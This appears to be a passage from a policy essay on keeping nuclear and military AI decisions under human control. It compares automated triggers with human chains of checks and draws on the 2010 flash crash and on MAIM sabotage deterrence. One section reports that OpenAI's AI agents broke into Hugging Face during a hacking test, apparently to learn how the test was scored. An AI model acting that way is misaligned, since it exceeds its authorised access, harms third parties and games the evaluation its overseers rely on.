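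The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had made a separate agreement. He said AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and that neither side should launch a major operation "without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement released after the talks mentions this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. According to the Chinese state news agency, quoted in Rediff (2026), Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". This is consistent with Bessent's account but does not confirm the military part.

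If Bessent's account is accurate, the two leaders' agreement is broader than the 2024 statement because it also covers conventional operations. But a leader who only armed an automated system could say that a human had been "involved". The 2024 statement is still better evidence of what China accepts for nuclear weapons, because it names them and both governments published it.

On 4 December the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, and warned about AI in command and early-warning systems. The Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. The appeal therefore does not commit them to anything.

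### The American defence bill for fiscal 2027

American law may soon contain a stricter rule than Section 1638, which is a statement of policy. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act that would prohibit using autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee did not include Senator Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

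The draft would require that people can supervise and stop autonomous weapons and other military AI systems, and that these systems keep records of their target data and logic. It would also create a register of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's testing office would check how the systems perform, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

None of this was law by mid-November. The two chambers still had to agree on a common text and pass it. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the bill's future as uncertain, mainly because of disputes over spending and Iran.

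### Three designs tested against the wording

The table shows how each text would probably apply to three systems that a government might want to build while claiming to keep its commitments. The first is a direct trigger. The second resembles Perimeter, with a duty officer who can refuse to launch. In the third, the president decides whether to launch, but an AI writes the only assessment of an attack that the president sees. Some of these readings are debatable because governments have not agreed on definitions.

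| Text | Direct trigger | Perimeter-like system with an officer | AI writes the only assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 paper | Ruled out | Unclear | Ruled out unless a person checks it |
| Section 1638 | Unclear | Permitted | Permitted |
| Biden–Xi statement | Ruled out | Permitted | Permitted |
| Chinese white paper | Unclear | Permitted | Permitted |
| American report, 2026 | Ruled out | Unclear | Unclear |
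| Russian report, 2026 | Probably ruled out | Permitted | Permitted |
| Resolution 80/23 | Ruled out | Unclear | Unclear |
| Senate draft for fiscal 2027 | Ruled out | Permitted | Permitted |
| Trump–Xi agreement, as Bessent described it | Ruled out | Permitted | Permitted |

A government that wanted a direct trigger would have to argue that its leader made the decision when he armed the system. The Pentagon's definition of a human in the loop makes this harder to argue, because it requires a person to select and authorise specific targets. The president in Lowther and McGiffin's proposal might still meet that definition, since he would have chosen the responses in advance. If a machine sent the launch order and missile crews carried it out, the crews would supply the positive human action that Section 1638 calls for without having judged whether there was an attack. The section also covers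 only AI, so a trigger built from simple sensors and 1980s electronics might fall outside it.

Most of the texts permit a Perimeter-like system, in which a junior officer in a bunker could decide to launch, because they do not specify who must decide. In a defence strategy of June 2022, Britain made a stricter promise to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, which a junior officer's decision would not satisfy. But Britain also gives its submarine captains letters of last resort, so it presumably counts instructions that a prime minister wrote beforehand as political control.

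An AI-written assessment of an attack is the hardest case for these commitments. The president has full control of the decision and crews carry it out by hand, but everything the president has been told about the attack may be wrong. Only the 2022 paper clearly applies, and a government could comply with it by having an officer read the AI's text for a few seconds and approve it.

Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative argues in the group's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that it is unclear what human control means when leaders rely on AI assessments, or when AI has left them too little time to do otherwise. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions stay in human hands. He also said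 there are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start a war, so governments would be setting those limits partly by guesswork.

### Why compliance is hard to verify

Satellites can photograph missile silos and inspectors can count them, but neither can tell from outside whether a computer sends a launch order itself or waits for an officer. The two systems could use the same bunkers, cables and antennas and differ by one software setting. Even if a state let inspectors read the code, it could install a different version after they left.

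States would also fear showing an enemy how to defeat the system, and inspectors would first need to know which computers to examine. Su and colleagues note that China uses the term NC3 mainly for the software of its command-and-control systems, while the American definition also covers situational awareness, planning and decision-making. A program that summarises warning data might therefore count as part of NC3 in one country but not the other.

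The human part of the system is no easier to check. Inspectors could watch an officer approve a launch in an exercise, but they could not tell whether the officer would ever refuse one.

Insiders sometimes reveal what inspectors cannot see, but in Perimeter's case this took years.

A government may keep a promise that nobody can verify if it has its own reasons to do so. Leaders rarely want to give up the power to decide on nuclear war, so most would probably avoid letting a machine launch weapons directly, even without a promise. This motive offers much less protection against an AI that shapes the president's information, because officials could adopt such tools one at a time to save work, without any leader deciding to break the commitment.

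### Fail-safe reviews and other safeguards

Some proposals would physically separate AI from the launch equipment. Pravda.Ru lists one-way data links with mandatory human operators, and mechanical locks that need two keys. With a one-way link, a faulty or hacked program in the intelligence network could send data to a command centre but could not reach the launch systems. This would be a good barrier against a machine issuing an order on its own, but it would not protect against a false assessment, because the link carries assessments to the people who decide.

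Fail-safe reviews, which are independent, periodic examinations of how nuclear and related systems might lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use, could deal with both problems. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out such reviews with AI in mind, and to include intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support. Reviewers could trace one assessment back from the president's screen and ask at each step what would happen if the program were wrong. A reviewer doing this at NORAD before June 1980 might have asked why its test messages looked like attack warnings.

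Each state can start a review without a treaty or foreign inspectors, but other states would learn little from it because the government would keep the findings secret. An adversary would have to take the government's word that the review was thorough and that the faults had been fixed. It is also difficult for reviewers to be independent of a government that chooses them and grants their security clearances.

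AI creates further difficulties for reviewers, some of which Williams herself describes. Earlier reviewers could assume that a system behaved largely as its designers intended and that engineers could test it adequately, but neither may be true of AI. Few people are qualified to review these systems, because those who build advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand the models. A review's findings may also no longer apply if the military retrains the model six months later. Requiring a new review before every important update would help, but it would delay repairs as well as new features.

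A broader objection is that safer procedures could make nuclear arsenals seem acceptable. The states that voted for resolution 80/23 affirmed that reducing nuclear risks is no substitute for disarmament. That is a reason to pursue disarmament alongside risk reduction, but it hardly justifies leaving a faulty warning system unexamined in the meantime.

In the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "woefully insufficient" and wants sustained talks between the nuclear-armed states. Su and colleagues suggest that states start such talks with easily achievable goals and identify the particular features of AI systems they find destabilising. China, Russia and the United States could use their promised dialogue to state whether arming a system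 counts as a human decision, and who must check an AI's assessment before it reaches a leader. None of them could verify the others' answers, but a government that had answered would find it harder to claim later that an automated system was consistent with its commitment to human control.

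## The risk of a direct trigger compared with that of a human chain

Most of the governments' commitments rule out a direct trigger but permit a human chain in which everyone relies on the same assessment. This distinction makes sense only if the people in the chain would stop most of the false alarms that would cause a machine to launch.

### A model of the two routes

Let r be the average number of false alarms per year that meet the criteria for a launch. A direct trigger launches by mistake an average of r × a times per year, where a is the fraction of time leaders keep it armed. For a human chain, the rate is r × q, where q is the chance that every check fails on the same alarm. If mistaken launches occur randomly at an average rate of λ per year, the chance of at least one in 30 years is 1 − e^(−30λ).

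The table uses invented numbers. It assumes that r is 0.1, or one such false alarm every ten years.

| Arrangement | Mistaken launches a year | Chance of at least one in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Direct trigger, always armed | 0.1 | 95% |
| Human chain with three independent checks, each missing one false alarm in ten | 0.0001 | 0.3% |
| The same chain, but one false alarm in ten defeats all three checks together | 0.01 | 26% |
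| Direct trigger, armed 1% of the time | 0.001 | 3% |
| Direct trigger, armed 1% of the time, with half of all false alarms occurring then | 0.05 | 78% |

If the three checks in the human chain are independent and each misses one false alarm in ten, the chain is a thousand times safer than a machine that is always armed (1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10). But if one false alarm in ten defeats all three checks, the chain is only about ten times safer. In that case, a trigger that leaders arm for three or four days a year looks safer than the human chain, provided that false alarms are no more common on those days.

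This comparison makes the trigger look safer than it would be, because a state that built one would probably keep its human chain as well, as the Soviet Union did. People could still launch on a false alarm while the trigger was off. Adding a trigger armed 1 per cent of the time to a chain with the common fault raises the 30-year risk from 26 to 28 per cent. The trigger reduces the total risk only if leaders rely on it instead of launching on warning themselves, as Yarynich hoped they would with Perimeter.

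The two routes may also differ in r, which should be much lower for a machine that waits for nuclear explosions. People have no fixed criteria, so a frightened leader might act on an alarm too weak to set off a machine.

### One fault behind several checks

Adding a fourth independent officer to the chain with the common fault would reduce its yearly risk by less than 1 per cent, because the other three already stop nearly all the alarms that the fourth could stop. Halving the share of alarms that no officer could stop would roughly halve the risk.

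*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a three-engine airliner that lost oil pressure in every engine on a flight from Miami because mechanics had left the sealing rings off all three oil plugs. The spare engines protected against a random breakdown but not against the same mistake made on all three.

In *Redundancy in Designs*, Yellman (2006) distinguishes failures that cause one another from failures that share an outside cause. Both kinds occur in military warning. On the Vincennes, the air-defence adviser passed on a petty officer's mistake without checking it. In November 1979, one set of test data put the same false attack on the screens of several command posts. An officer can avoid repeating a colleague's mistake by looking at the evidence before hearing the colleague's opinion, but this does not help if both of them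 are looking at the same false data.

An AI summary sent to every command post could become such an outside cause. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* recommends testing such tools with operators in realistic conditions, such as when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. These tests could measure how often one officer accepts an AI error. Multiplying the individual rates would still give a misleading value for q, because it assumes that officers err independently. Testers would have to give the same error to a whole chain at once and count how often it reached the top.

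### When false alarms come in crises

Leaders would probably arm a trigger only in a crisis, which may be when false alarms are most common. If half of all false alarms occur during crises, the trigger's 30-year risk is 78 per cent instead of 3 per cent, as the table shows.

A crisis would also affect the human chain. Suppose that half of all false alarms occur in crises, and that each of the three officers then fails to recognise half of them as false, instead of one in ten. If the officers' errors are still independent, the 30-year risk is about 17 per cent, which is far higher than 0.3 per cent but much lower than the trigger's 78 per cent. However, frightened officers are unlikely to err independently, because if they all expect an attack, they are all more likely to believe the same false alarm.

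### How likely an alarm is to be real

The chance that an alarm is real depends on how often attacks happen as well as on the quality of the sensors. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million. The warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises one false alarm per 1,000 days. A million days, or about 2,700 years, would bring on average one attack and 1,000 false alarms, so an alarm would be real about 0.1 per cent of the time:

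0.99 × 0.000001 ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.001) ≈ 0.001

If engineers made false alarms 100 times rarer, one would occur about every 270 years, but about ten out of eleven alarms would still be false.

A person who knows how rare attacks are has reason to doubt even a warning that looks perfect on the screen. Designers could program the same knowledge into a machine, but the machine would then almost never launch on a peacetime alarm, so there would be little point in arming it.

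If the daily chance of an attack rises to one in 1,000 during a crisis, about half of the original warning system's alarms are real. But nobody can measure this chance. If leaders believe it is one in 1,000 when it is really one in 100,000, they will think an alarm has about an even chance of being real, when only about one in 100 is.

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Blair on NORAD's procedures for judging whether an attack was under way. Blair wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, meaning its general view of whether war was likely. Any two of the three could justify high confidence in an attack, so one false sensor report might be enough when tensions were already high. NORAD was also prepared to count an unexplained sensor failure during a nuclear crisis as a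 sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it.

A rule that counts tension as a second sensor loses much of the protection of requiring two real sensors, because tension is not evidence that a particular missile exists. It is still reasonable to take a warning more seriously when war is likely.

### Perrow, Sagan and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that some systems will eventually have serious accidents, however hard people try to prevent them, because they are both complex and tightly coupled. The parts of a complex system affect one another in ways that its designers did not foresee and its operators cannot quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, each step quickly leads to the next in a fixed order, with little slack to absorb a mistake. Some systems have only one of these properties, such as a dam, which is tightly coupled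 but fails in ways engineers can understand, or a university, which is complex but can usually delay or reverse a bad decision.

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania combined four failures, each of which the operators could have handled by itself. Their instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and they made the damage worse by following their training. Perrow calls such accidents normal because they are an inescapable property of the system, even if they are very rare.

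A direct trigger makes nuclear warning more tightly coupled, because nothing can interrupt the step from a finding of attack to a launch. A human chain adds some slack, but not much if it has to finish within eight minutes. Waiting for the missiles to land adds far more. By Perrow's reasoning, the choice between launching on warning and riding out an attack may matter as much as the choice between a direct trigger and a human chain.

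Perrow also describes a dilemma that closely fits nuclear command. A tightly coupled system needs central control because there is no time for decentralized decisions, but a complex system needs decisions to be made by the people closest to the fault. Petrov could doubt the computer's reliability rating because he had worked on the system. Andropov would not have had that knowledge, yet only the leadership could properly decide on a launch.

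Sagan applied the theory to American nuclear forces in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, using near-accidents he had uncovered. A short summary, *Limits of safety* (1995), gives three reasons why these organisations cannot become as safe as they would like. Extra safety devices often introduce hidden shared faults, tight coupling makes failures spread, and self-interest within the organisations limits what they learn from accidents.

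Sagan later extended the first point to the guards at nuclear plants. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan 2008) lists three problems Sagan identified with adding more guards: one error can defeat them all, each may leave the work to the others, and managers may take more risks because they feel protected. A computer simulation supported two of the three. All three could plausibly arise in a nuclear chain. For example, a warning officer may check less carefully because a general will check later, and a leader may arm an automatic system more readily because a crew can still refuse to launch.

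Extra checks can still be useful. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replies that Sagan's arguments do not rule out a substantial benefit from more guards, as Sagan acknowledges. In the invented example, the three officers prevent nine in ten mistaken launches despite the common fault.

Researchers who study high-reliability organisations are more optimistic. They looked at aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other dangerous operations that have few disasters, and attributed the safety record to training, shared safety goals, learning from mistakes and overlapping checks. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can stop a landing. A defender of nuclear forces could add that decades of false alarms have never led to a launch.

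Dulac and colleagues object that the organisations in these studies had time to correct mistakes. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart to allow for this, and a carrier in peacetime can postpone landings in bad weather. Officers judging a missile warning have no comparable way to gain time. Sagan compared the two theories with the nuclear record and found the optimistic one inadequate, though he also wrote that the forces performed "with more success than we should have reasonably expected" (quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*).

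The absence of a mistaken launch cannot settle the argument, because a risk of 1 per cent a year would still leave about an even chance of getting through 70 years without one.

Dulac and colleagues think Perrow is too pessimistic as well, because the only engineering remedy he considers is redundancy. Engineers can also remove hazards, simplify designs and loosen the connections between parts. This criticism seems right for nuclear warning, where a state would probably gain more by giving up launch on warning than by adding another officer to the conference call.

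An accident can also happen when every component works. As the Mars Polar Lander came down, its landing legs unfolded and produced stray signals. The software's engineers had been led to expect that such signals meant a landing, so the software shut off the engines too early. A second computer with the same instructions would have done the same. A direct trigger could fail in this way if its designers overlooked a harmless event that meets the launch criteria, and testing against those criteria would not expose the mistake.

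### The estimates of Barrett, Baum and Hostetler

Barrett and colleagues built a more detailed model of inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia, in which one country launches because it wrongly believes it is under attack. They followed false alarms through the series of conferences that American officers used in 1979 and 1980. At each stage they multiplied the rate of alarms by the chance that an alarm would go further, then added the resulting rates for the different routes to a launch. Because most of the inputs were uncertain, they gave each a range and had a computer draw 10,000 combinations of values.

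| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display conferences | 43 to 255 a year | American records, 1977–1983 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 0 or 2 a year | American records, 1977–1983 |
| US–Russian crises | 0 to 0.06 a year, most likely 0.02 | One to three in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban missile crisis |
| Chance that leaders launch on an alarm that reaches them, outside a crisis | Anything from 0 to 1, average 1/3 | One case, the 1995 rocket |
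| The same chance in a crisis | Anything from 0 to 1, average 1/2 | No cases |

Their mean estimate was 0.02 inadvertent wars a year and the median was 0.009, with a 90 per cent range from 0.0002 to 0.07. If the rate stayed constant for 30 years, the risk of at least one such war would be 0.6 per cent at the low end of this range and 88 per cent at the high end. On the assumption that leaders would never launch outside a crisis, the mean fell to 0.01 and the median to 0.003.

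Crises therefore produce about half of the mean risk, although on these inputs the two countries would spend an average of only about 14 hours a year in one. The main reason is that Barrett and colleagues count less serious alarms in a crisis if officers cannot resolve them before the time to decide runs out. They assume that officers need an average of about three and a half minutes to resolve an alarm. With 16 minutes available, about 1 per cent of alarms would still be unresolved (e^(−16/3.5)). With the three and a quarter minutes that the United States might have against submarine missiles, 40 per cent would be. Russia might have no time against such missiles, in which case every such alarm would be unresolved.

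This explains why distance helps so much in their model. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.009 to 0.003 a year. If both instead lowered the alert level of their forces half of the time, it would fall to 0.005, close to the simple model's result for a trigger armed half of the time. Lowering the alert level part of the time has the same weakness as arming a trigger part of the time, because leaders could raise the alert level just when false alarms became more common. Barrett later advised the United States to do what it could to make Russia less likely to activate Perimeter, according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2020).

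The weakest inputs matter most for comparing people with machines. No leader is known to have launched on a false alarm, and Barrett and colleagues had at most one case of a leader considering it. They used a standard formula that starts by treating every probability of launch as equally likely and lowers the average as harmless cases accumulate. With one harmless case, the average chance of a launch is one in three. If Podvig is right that the 1995 alarm probably never reached Yeltsin, the incident was less serious than people thought, yet the average rises to one in two because no case is left.

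Barrett and colleagues did not model a direct trigger, but their inputs allow a rough comparison. If a machine launched on every false alarm that would have reached a leader, the mean risk would roughly triple outside crises and double during them, from 0.02 to about 0.05 a year. These estimates reflect how little anyone knows about the leader's judgment, so they are not good evidence that it achieves little. The comparison also favors the machine, because officers would already have filtered the alarms it acted on. A machine that launched on every American threat assessment conference would have fired about six times in seven years.

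The records are also old and perhaps incomplete. NORAD stopped publishing its alarm counts in the mid-1980s. Odom reported a third threat assessment conference in 1978, but the records used in the model show no more than two in any year.

Martin Hellman, whose work Barrett and colleagues drew on, had estimated the risk of nuclear deterrence failing at about 1 per cent a year. His estimate covers every cause of war, so its similarity to theirs does not really confirm either figure. The historical record limits the rate of inadvertent war only loosely. After 37 years without such a war, a standard test rejects average rates above 0.08 a year with 95 per cent confidence. Extending the count to 2026 lowers that limit to about 0.06, which rules out little more than the top of the range.

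### Failing to retaliate

Any check that can prevent a launch on a false alarm can also prevent one on a real warning, which is again the trade-off between positive and negative control. If three officers all had to confirm a warning, and each independently rejected one real warning in ten, the chain would fail to launch on 27 per cent of real warnings (1 − 0.9³). A direct trigger would miss only the attacks that its sensors missed.

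If the chance of an attack is one in a million each day, an attack would come about once in 2,700 years, and the officers would wrongly reject the warning of a real attack about once in 10,000 years. The permanently armed trigger would launch by mistake once every ten years. At these rates, it would start far more wars than it prevented, even if it deterred every attack. It could prevent more wars than it started only if false alarms that met its criteria were rarer than attacks.

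The calculation is more favourable to automation in a severe crisis. Suppose the daily chance of an attack is one in 1,000 and false alarms stay at their usual rate of 0.1 a year. Arming the trigger would then prevent more wars than it caused if it deterred more than about 27 per cent of attacks. But if the crisis made false alarms four times as frequent, the trigger would cause more wars than it prevented even if it deterred every attack.

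A trigger seems very unlikely to deter that many attacks beyond those the ordinary nuclear threat would deter. In the example with three officers, an attacker would still face a 73 per cent chance of retaliation before impact, and submarines could retaliate later even if the officers rejected the warning. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) goes further and describes rapid launch as having no appreciable security benefit. That claim may be too strong for a state whose weapons are mostly in silos, or whose submarines an enemy can find.

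Automation has more to offer if an attack kills the leaders, though predelegation could cover that case too.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute says further analysis should examine how measures against inadvertent war affect the risk of deliberate war. This applies to removing a direct trigger, which might make a decapitating strike more tempting.

### Who is responsible for a mistaken launch

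After a mistaken launch through a human chain, investigators would have people to question. Perrow notes that investigators generally blame operators first, because the organisation then needs better training rather than an expensive redesign. According to Dulac and colleagues, organisations praise operators who break the rules if the result is good and punish them if it is bad. Soviet investigators questioned Petrov's conduct even though he had been right.

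An officer who expects this treatment has a reason to pass on a doubtful warning, because a superior will then share the blame. If several officers do the same, a leader may receive a warning that nobody in the chain firmly believes. Each officer can then truthfully say that others contributed to the mistake.

With a direct trigger, no operator makes the final decision, so the responsibility lies mainly with the leader who armed the machine, the officials who set its criteria and the engineers who built and tested it. They can't excuse themselves by saying that a false alarm deceived them in the last few minutes. They knew that false alarms happen and chose a system in which one could start a war, probably with more time to think than any president would have during an attack.

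Still, it might be hard to identify one person at fault. The leader may have inherited the machine from a predecessor, and the engineers may have built exactly what the officials asked for, as the programmers of the Mars lander did. Putting a president at the end of the process would not make responsibility much clearer if he had only an AI's assessment and two minutes. He would have made the decision, but it would be unfair to blame him for missing an error he had no way to discover.

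After a nuclear war there might be no investigation, so the fear of blame can prevent a mistaken launch only if people know beforehand what they will have to answer for. A government could require a named official to approve the launch criteria and the leader to set a time for the system to switch itself off. It could also name the officer who must compare an AI assessment with the sensor data, and promise not to punish that officer for doubting, in good faith, an assessment that turns out to be right.

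## Where comparisons with nuclear alerts fail

The Cold War false alarms are weak evidence for either of the two opposite lessons people tend to draw from them. Optimists expect people to stop false alarms caused by AI because people stopped every one during the Cold War. Pessimists think people were lucky then and conclude that any automation of nuclear command will end in disaster.

### Luck and sound design

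If a false alarm had led to nuclear war, there might be no historians left to record it. The historical record therefore contains only false alarms that ended harmlessly, just as a survey of returning climbers would leave out those who fell.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten false alarms have reached someone who could have launched. If each alarm had a 10 per cent chance of causing a launch, the chance of no launches at all would be 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰). If each had a 0.1 per cent chance, it would be 99 per cent. A record with no launches is therefore only about three times as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one.

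Even this comparison assumes that someone would have survived to record a bad outcome. If every mistaken launch killed everyone, any historian alive to review ten alarms would find that all ten had been harmless, so the clean record would be no evidence that such alarms are safe. A small nuclear war would leave many survivors, so the record is probably some evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than the comparison assumes.

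The details of each incident are more useful than the number of incidents. In June 1980 the sensors had detected nothing, so other officers would probably have dismissed the alarm too. Petrov had less evidence, and his judgment looks more like luck, though his superiors would probably have waited anyway.

Another selection effect makes people look luckier than they were. Writers retell the few frightening alarms, but not the thousands of routine conferences in which duty officers examined a harmless signal.

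The pessimists' conclusion also doesn't follow from their premise. If only luck prevented a launch, people are bad at recognising false alarms, and replacing them with a machine would remove less protection than it seems to. Reliance on luck is a stronger reason not to launch on warning at all than not to automate it. It gives no reason to reject a program that can only hold back a launch, such as one that checks a warning message against the direct sensor data.

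### A failed chip and a shared model

The optimists assume that AI errors will resemble the errors people have caught before. The chip that failed in 1980 was in one device. NORAD's own display got its data by another route and never showed an attack, so officers could notice the mismatch within minutes. Engineers later ran the same equipment until the error recurred, which helped them trace it.

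If four command posts share a learned model, they will probably share its mistakes. If staff at one post telephoned another to check a false warning, the second post would probably confirm it, making the warning more convincing. Nobody could work out what was wrong with the model in the few minutes available.

Officers may not need to diagnose the fault, though, if they have information that it cannot affect, as they did in June 1980. A command post could keep such information available by showing officers the raw satellite and radar data beside the model's assessment and having them practise reading the data. The optimists may be right about a military that takes these steps, but the alarms of 1979 and 1980 give no reason to trust a military without them.

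### The crash of 6 May 2010

In the Cold War alarms, one side was mistaken while the other continued its normal operations. If both sides automate, each system's reactions become evidence the other acts on. Nobody has seen two nuclear systems interact this way, but automated traders reacted to one another in a similar way on the American stock market on 6 May 2010.

The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of two American market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC. The trouble began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks an index of 500 large American companies. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, did much of the trading.

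| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund's program starts to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders, who have built up about 3,300 contracts, sell some 2,000, and the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | They trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange automatically stops trading in the contract for five seconds |
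| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to recover |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The fund's program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and rapidly resold them, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster, although longer-term buyers had arguably not yet absorbed what it had already sold. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas the fund had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, partly by hand and partly with programs that took price into account.

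The fund's program followed its users' instructions, and the regulators did not blame a broken component. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) used detailed trading records to study how the other programs behaved. They concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by rushing to trade ahead of slower participants.

Two automated military systems could fall into a similar loop. Suppose each country's system raises its alert in proportion to any rise it detects on the other side, and a false alarm causes an initial rise of one unit. If each system responds with a rise 80 per cent as large as the one it detects, the rises shrink (1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on) and add up to 5. If each responds with a rise 120 per cent as large, the rises keep growing until something stops them. Each country could test its own system for years without finding the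 problem, because it appears only when the two systems interact.

### Why rival militaries have no common pause

An automatic five-second pause in trading ended the fall in the E-Mini, so automation does not always make a crisis worse. In Senate testimony on behalf of the exchange, Duffy (2010) said that the price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second just before the pause and rose more than 40 points in the three minutes after it. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credited the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a committee advising the regulators agreed that the pause had worked well but thought five seconds might be too short if major news broke.

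The pause worked partly because the exchange could stop all trading in the contract at once, so nobody gained by carrying on. In the wider stock market, many firms' systems paused separately when prices fell. Their staff had to check whether the data were wrong, and some feared that a catastrophe had happened that they had not yet heard about. Many firms traded less or withdrew, leaving so few buyers that some shares sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at the most extreme prices.

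No authority can pause the automated systems of two rival militaries the way an exchange can pause trading. A country that paused its system alone would be exposed if a reported attack were real, and it could not verify that the other side had paused too. The two countries could agree on a signal that would pause both systems, but a state planning a surprise attack could send it before attacking. A pause would not stop missiles already in flight, and nobody could cancel a launch afterwards as the exchanges cancelled bad trades.

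Each side could still slow its own system down by making it wait for nuclear explosions before responding, so that a rise in the other side's alert level alone could not trigger a response. Waiting adds little risk if that side's submarines are safe from attack. Leaders could also talk to each other if they had enough time before the machines acted.

### Automated cyber counter-attack

Other automated penalties can be much milder than a nuclear strike. A military could program its networks to respond to an intrusion by first blocking the attacker's traffic, then disabling the attacking computer, then damaging the attacker's other systems. Operators can undo the first step within minutes. They also don't face the half-hour deadline of a nuclear alert. A network may be losing data every second, but blocking the traffic often stops the loss, and any punishment can wait.

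A direct trigger can make sense for a mild cyber response even if most of the machine's findings are wrong. Acting on a finding is worthwhile if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, where p is the chance that the finding is right, B is the harm prevented if it is right and C is the harm done if it is wrong. If blocking an intruder prevents 9 units of harm and blocking an innocent user does 1, blocking is worthwhile whenever p is above 10 per cent. Nuclear retaliation does not stop warheads already in flight, so B might be 1 and C 99, and p would have to exceed 99 per cent.

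For harsher responses, C also has to include the other side's reaction. If a program wrongly disables a country's computers, that country has suffered a real attack, and its own program may retaliate. Engineers may be able to reverse the first penalty but not the retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) note in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that American generals have indicated they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear force.

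Evidence of a cyberattack is also harder to interpret than a missile track. An intruder often works through other people's computers, so the traffic may seem to come from a hospital in a third country. A false missile warning becomes obvious within half an hour, when nothing lands, but a mistake about who carried out a cyberattack may never come to light. Some attacks go unnoticed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing an enemy had already compromised its systems.

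Even when investigators trace an attack to the right computers, there may be no human decision to punish. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Nobody at OpenAI had decided to attack the company. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, judged in an August report that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. By its own account, OpenAI did not learn until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

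An automated counter-attack on the agents' computers would have hit the right machines. But if the victim had been a foreign defence ministry, its retaliation program might have classified the break-in as an American attack, although no American official had ordered it. For the first week, the ministry could not have learned the truth even by asking OpenAI. Punishing the company might still encourage it to contain its agents better, but a fine several months later could do that too.

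### Sabotage of rival AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang apply deterrence to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every field. They expect states to sabotage any rival project that threatens to give one country lasting dominance, and they think the threat of sabotage could discourage such projects. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could range from secretly spoiling a model's training to physically attacking data centres.

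MAIM does not require automation. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a critical commentary, mentions only in passing that a finding might set off sabotage plans automatically. But a state could build such a trigger if it feared its officials would act too slowly.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect the move from fully automated AI research to superintelligence to take months or years, as most projections do. A government would then have time to investigate, so a direct trigger would gain it almost nothing. David Abecassis, one of the critics they answer, thinks the move could take only days or weeks. That speed would be the strongest argument for automating sabotage, but it would also leave people the least time to discover that the monitoring was wrong.

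The monitoring could easily be wrong. The commentary in AI Frontiers describes a scenario in which American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and infer a race to superintelligence, when China is really preparing a national cloud-computing service. Officials could just as plausibly underestimate a rival's progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had needed much less computing infrastructure than rival American models, so counting chips would have been a poor way to judge the company's progress. Each country may also fear that the other will attack because of such a mistake, and decide to attack first.

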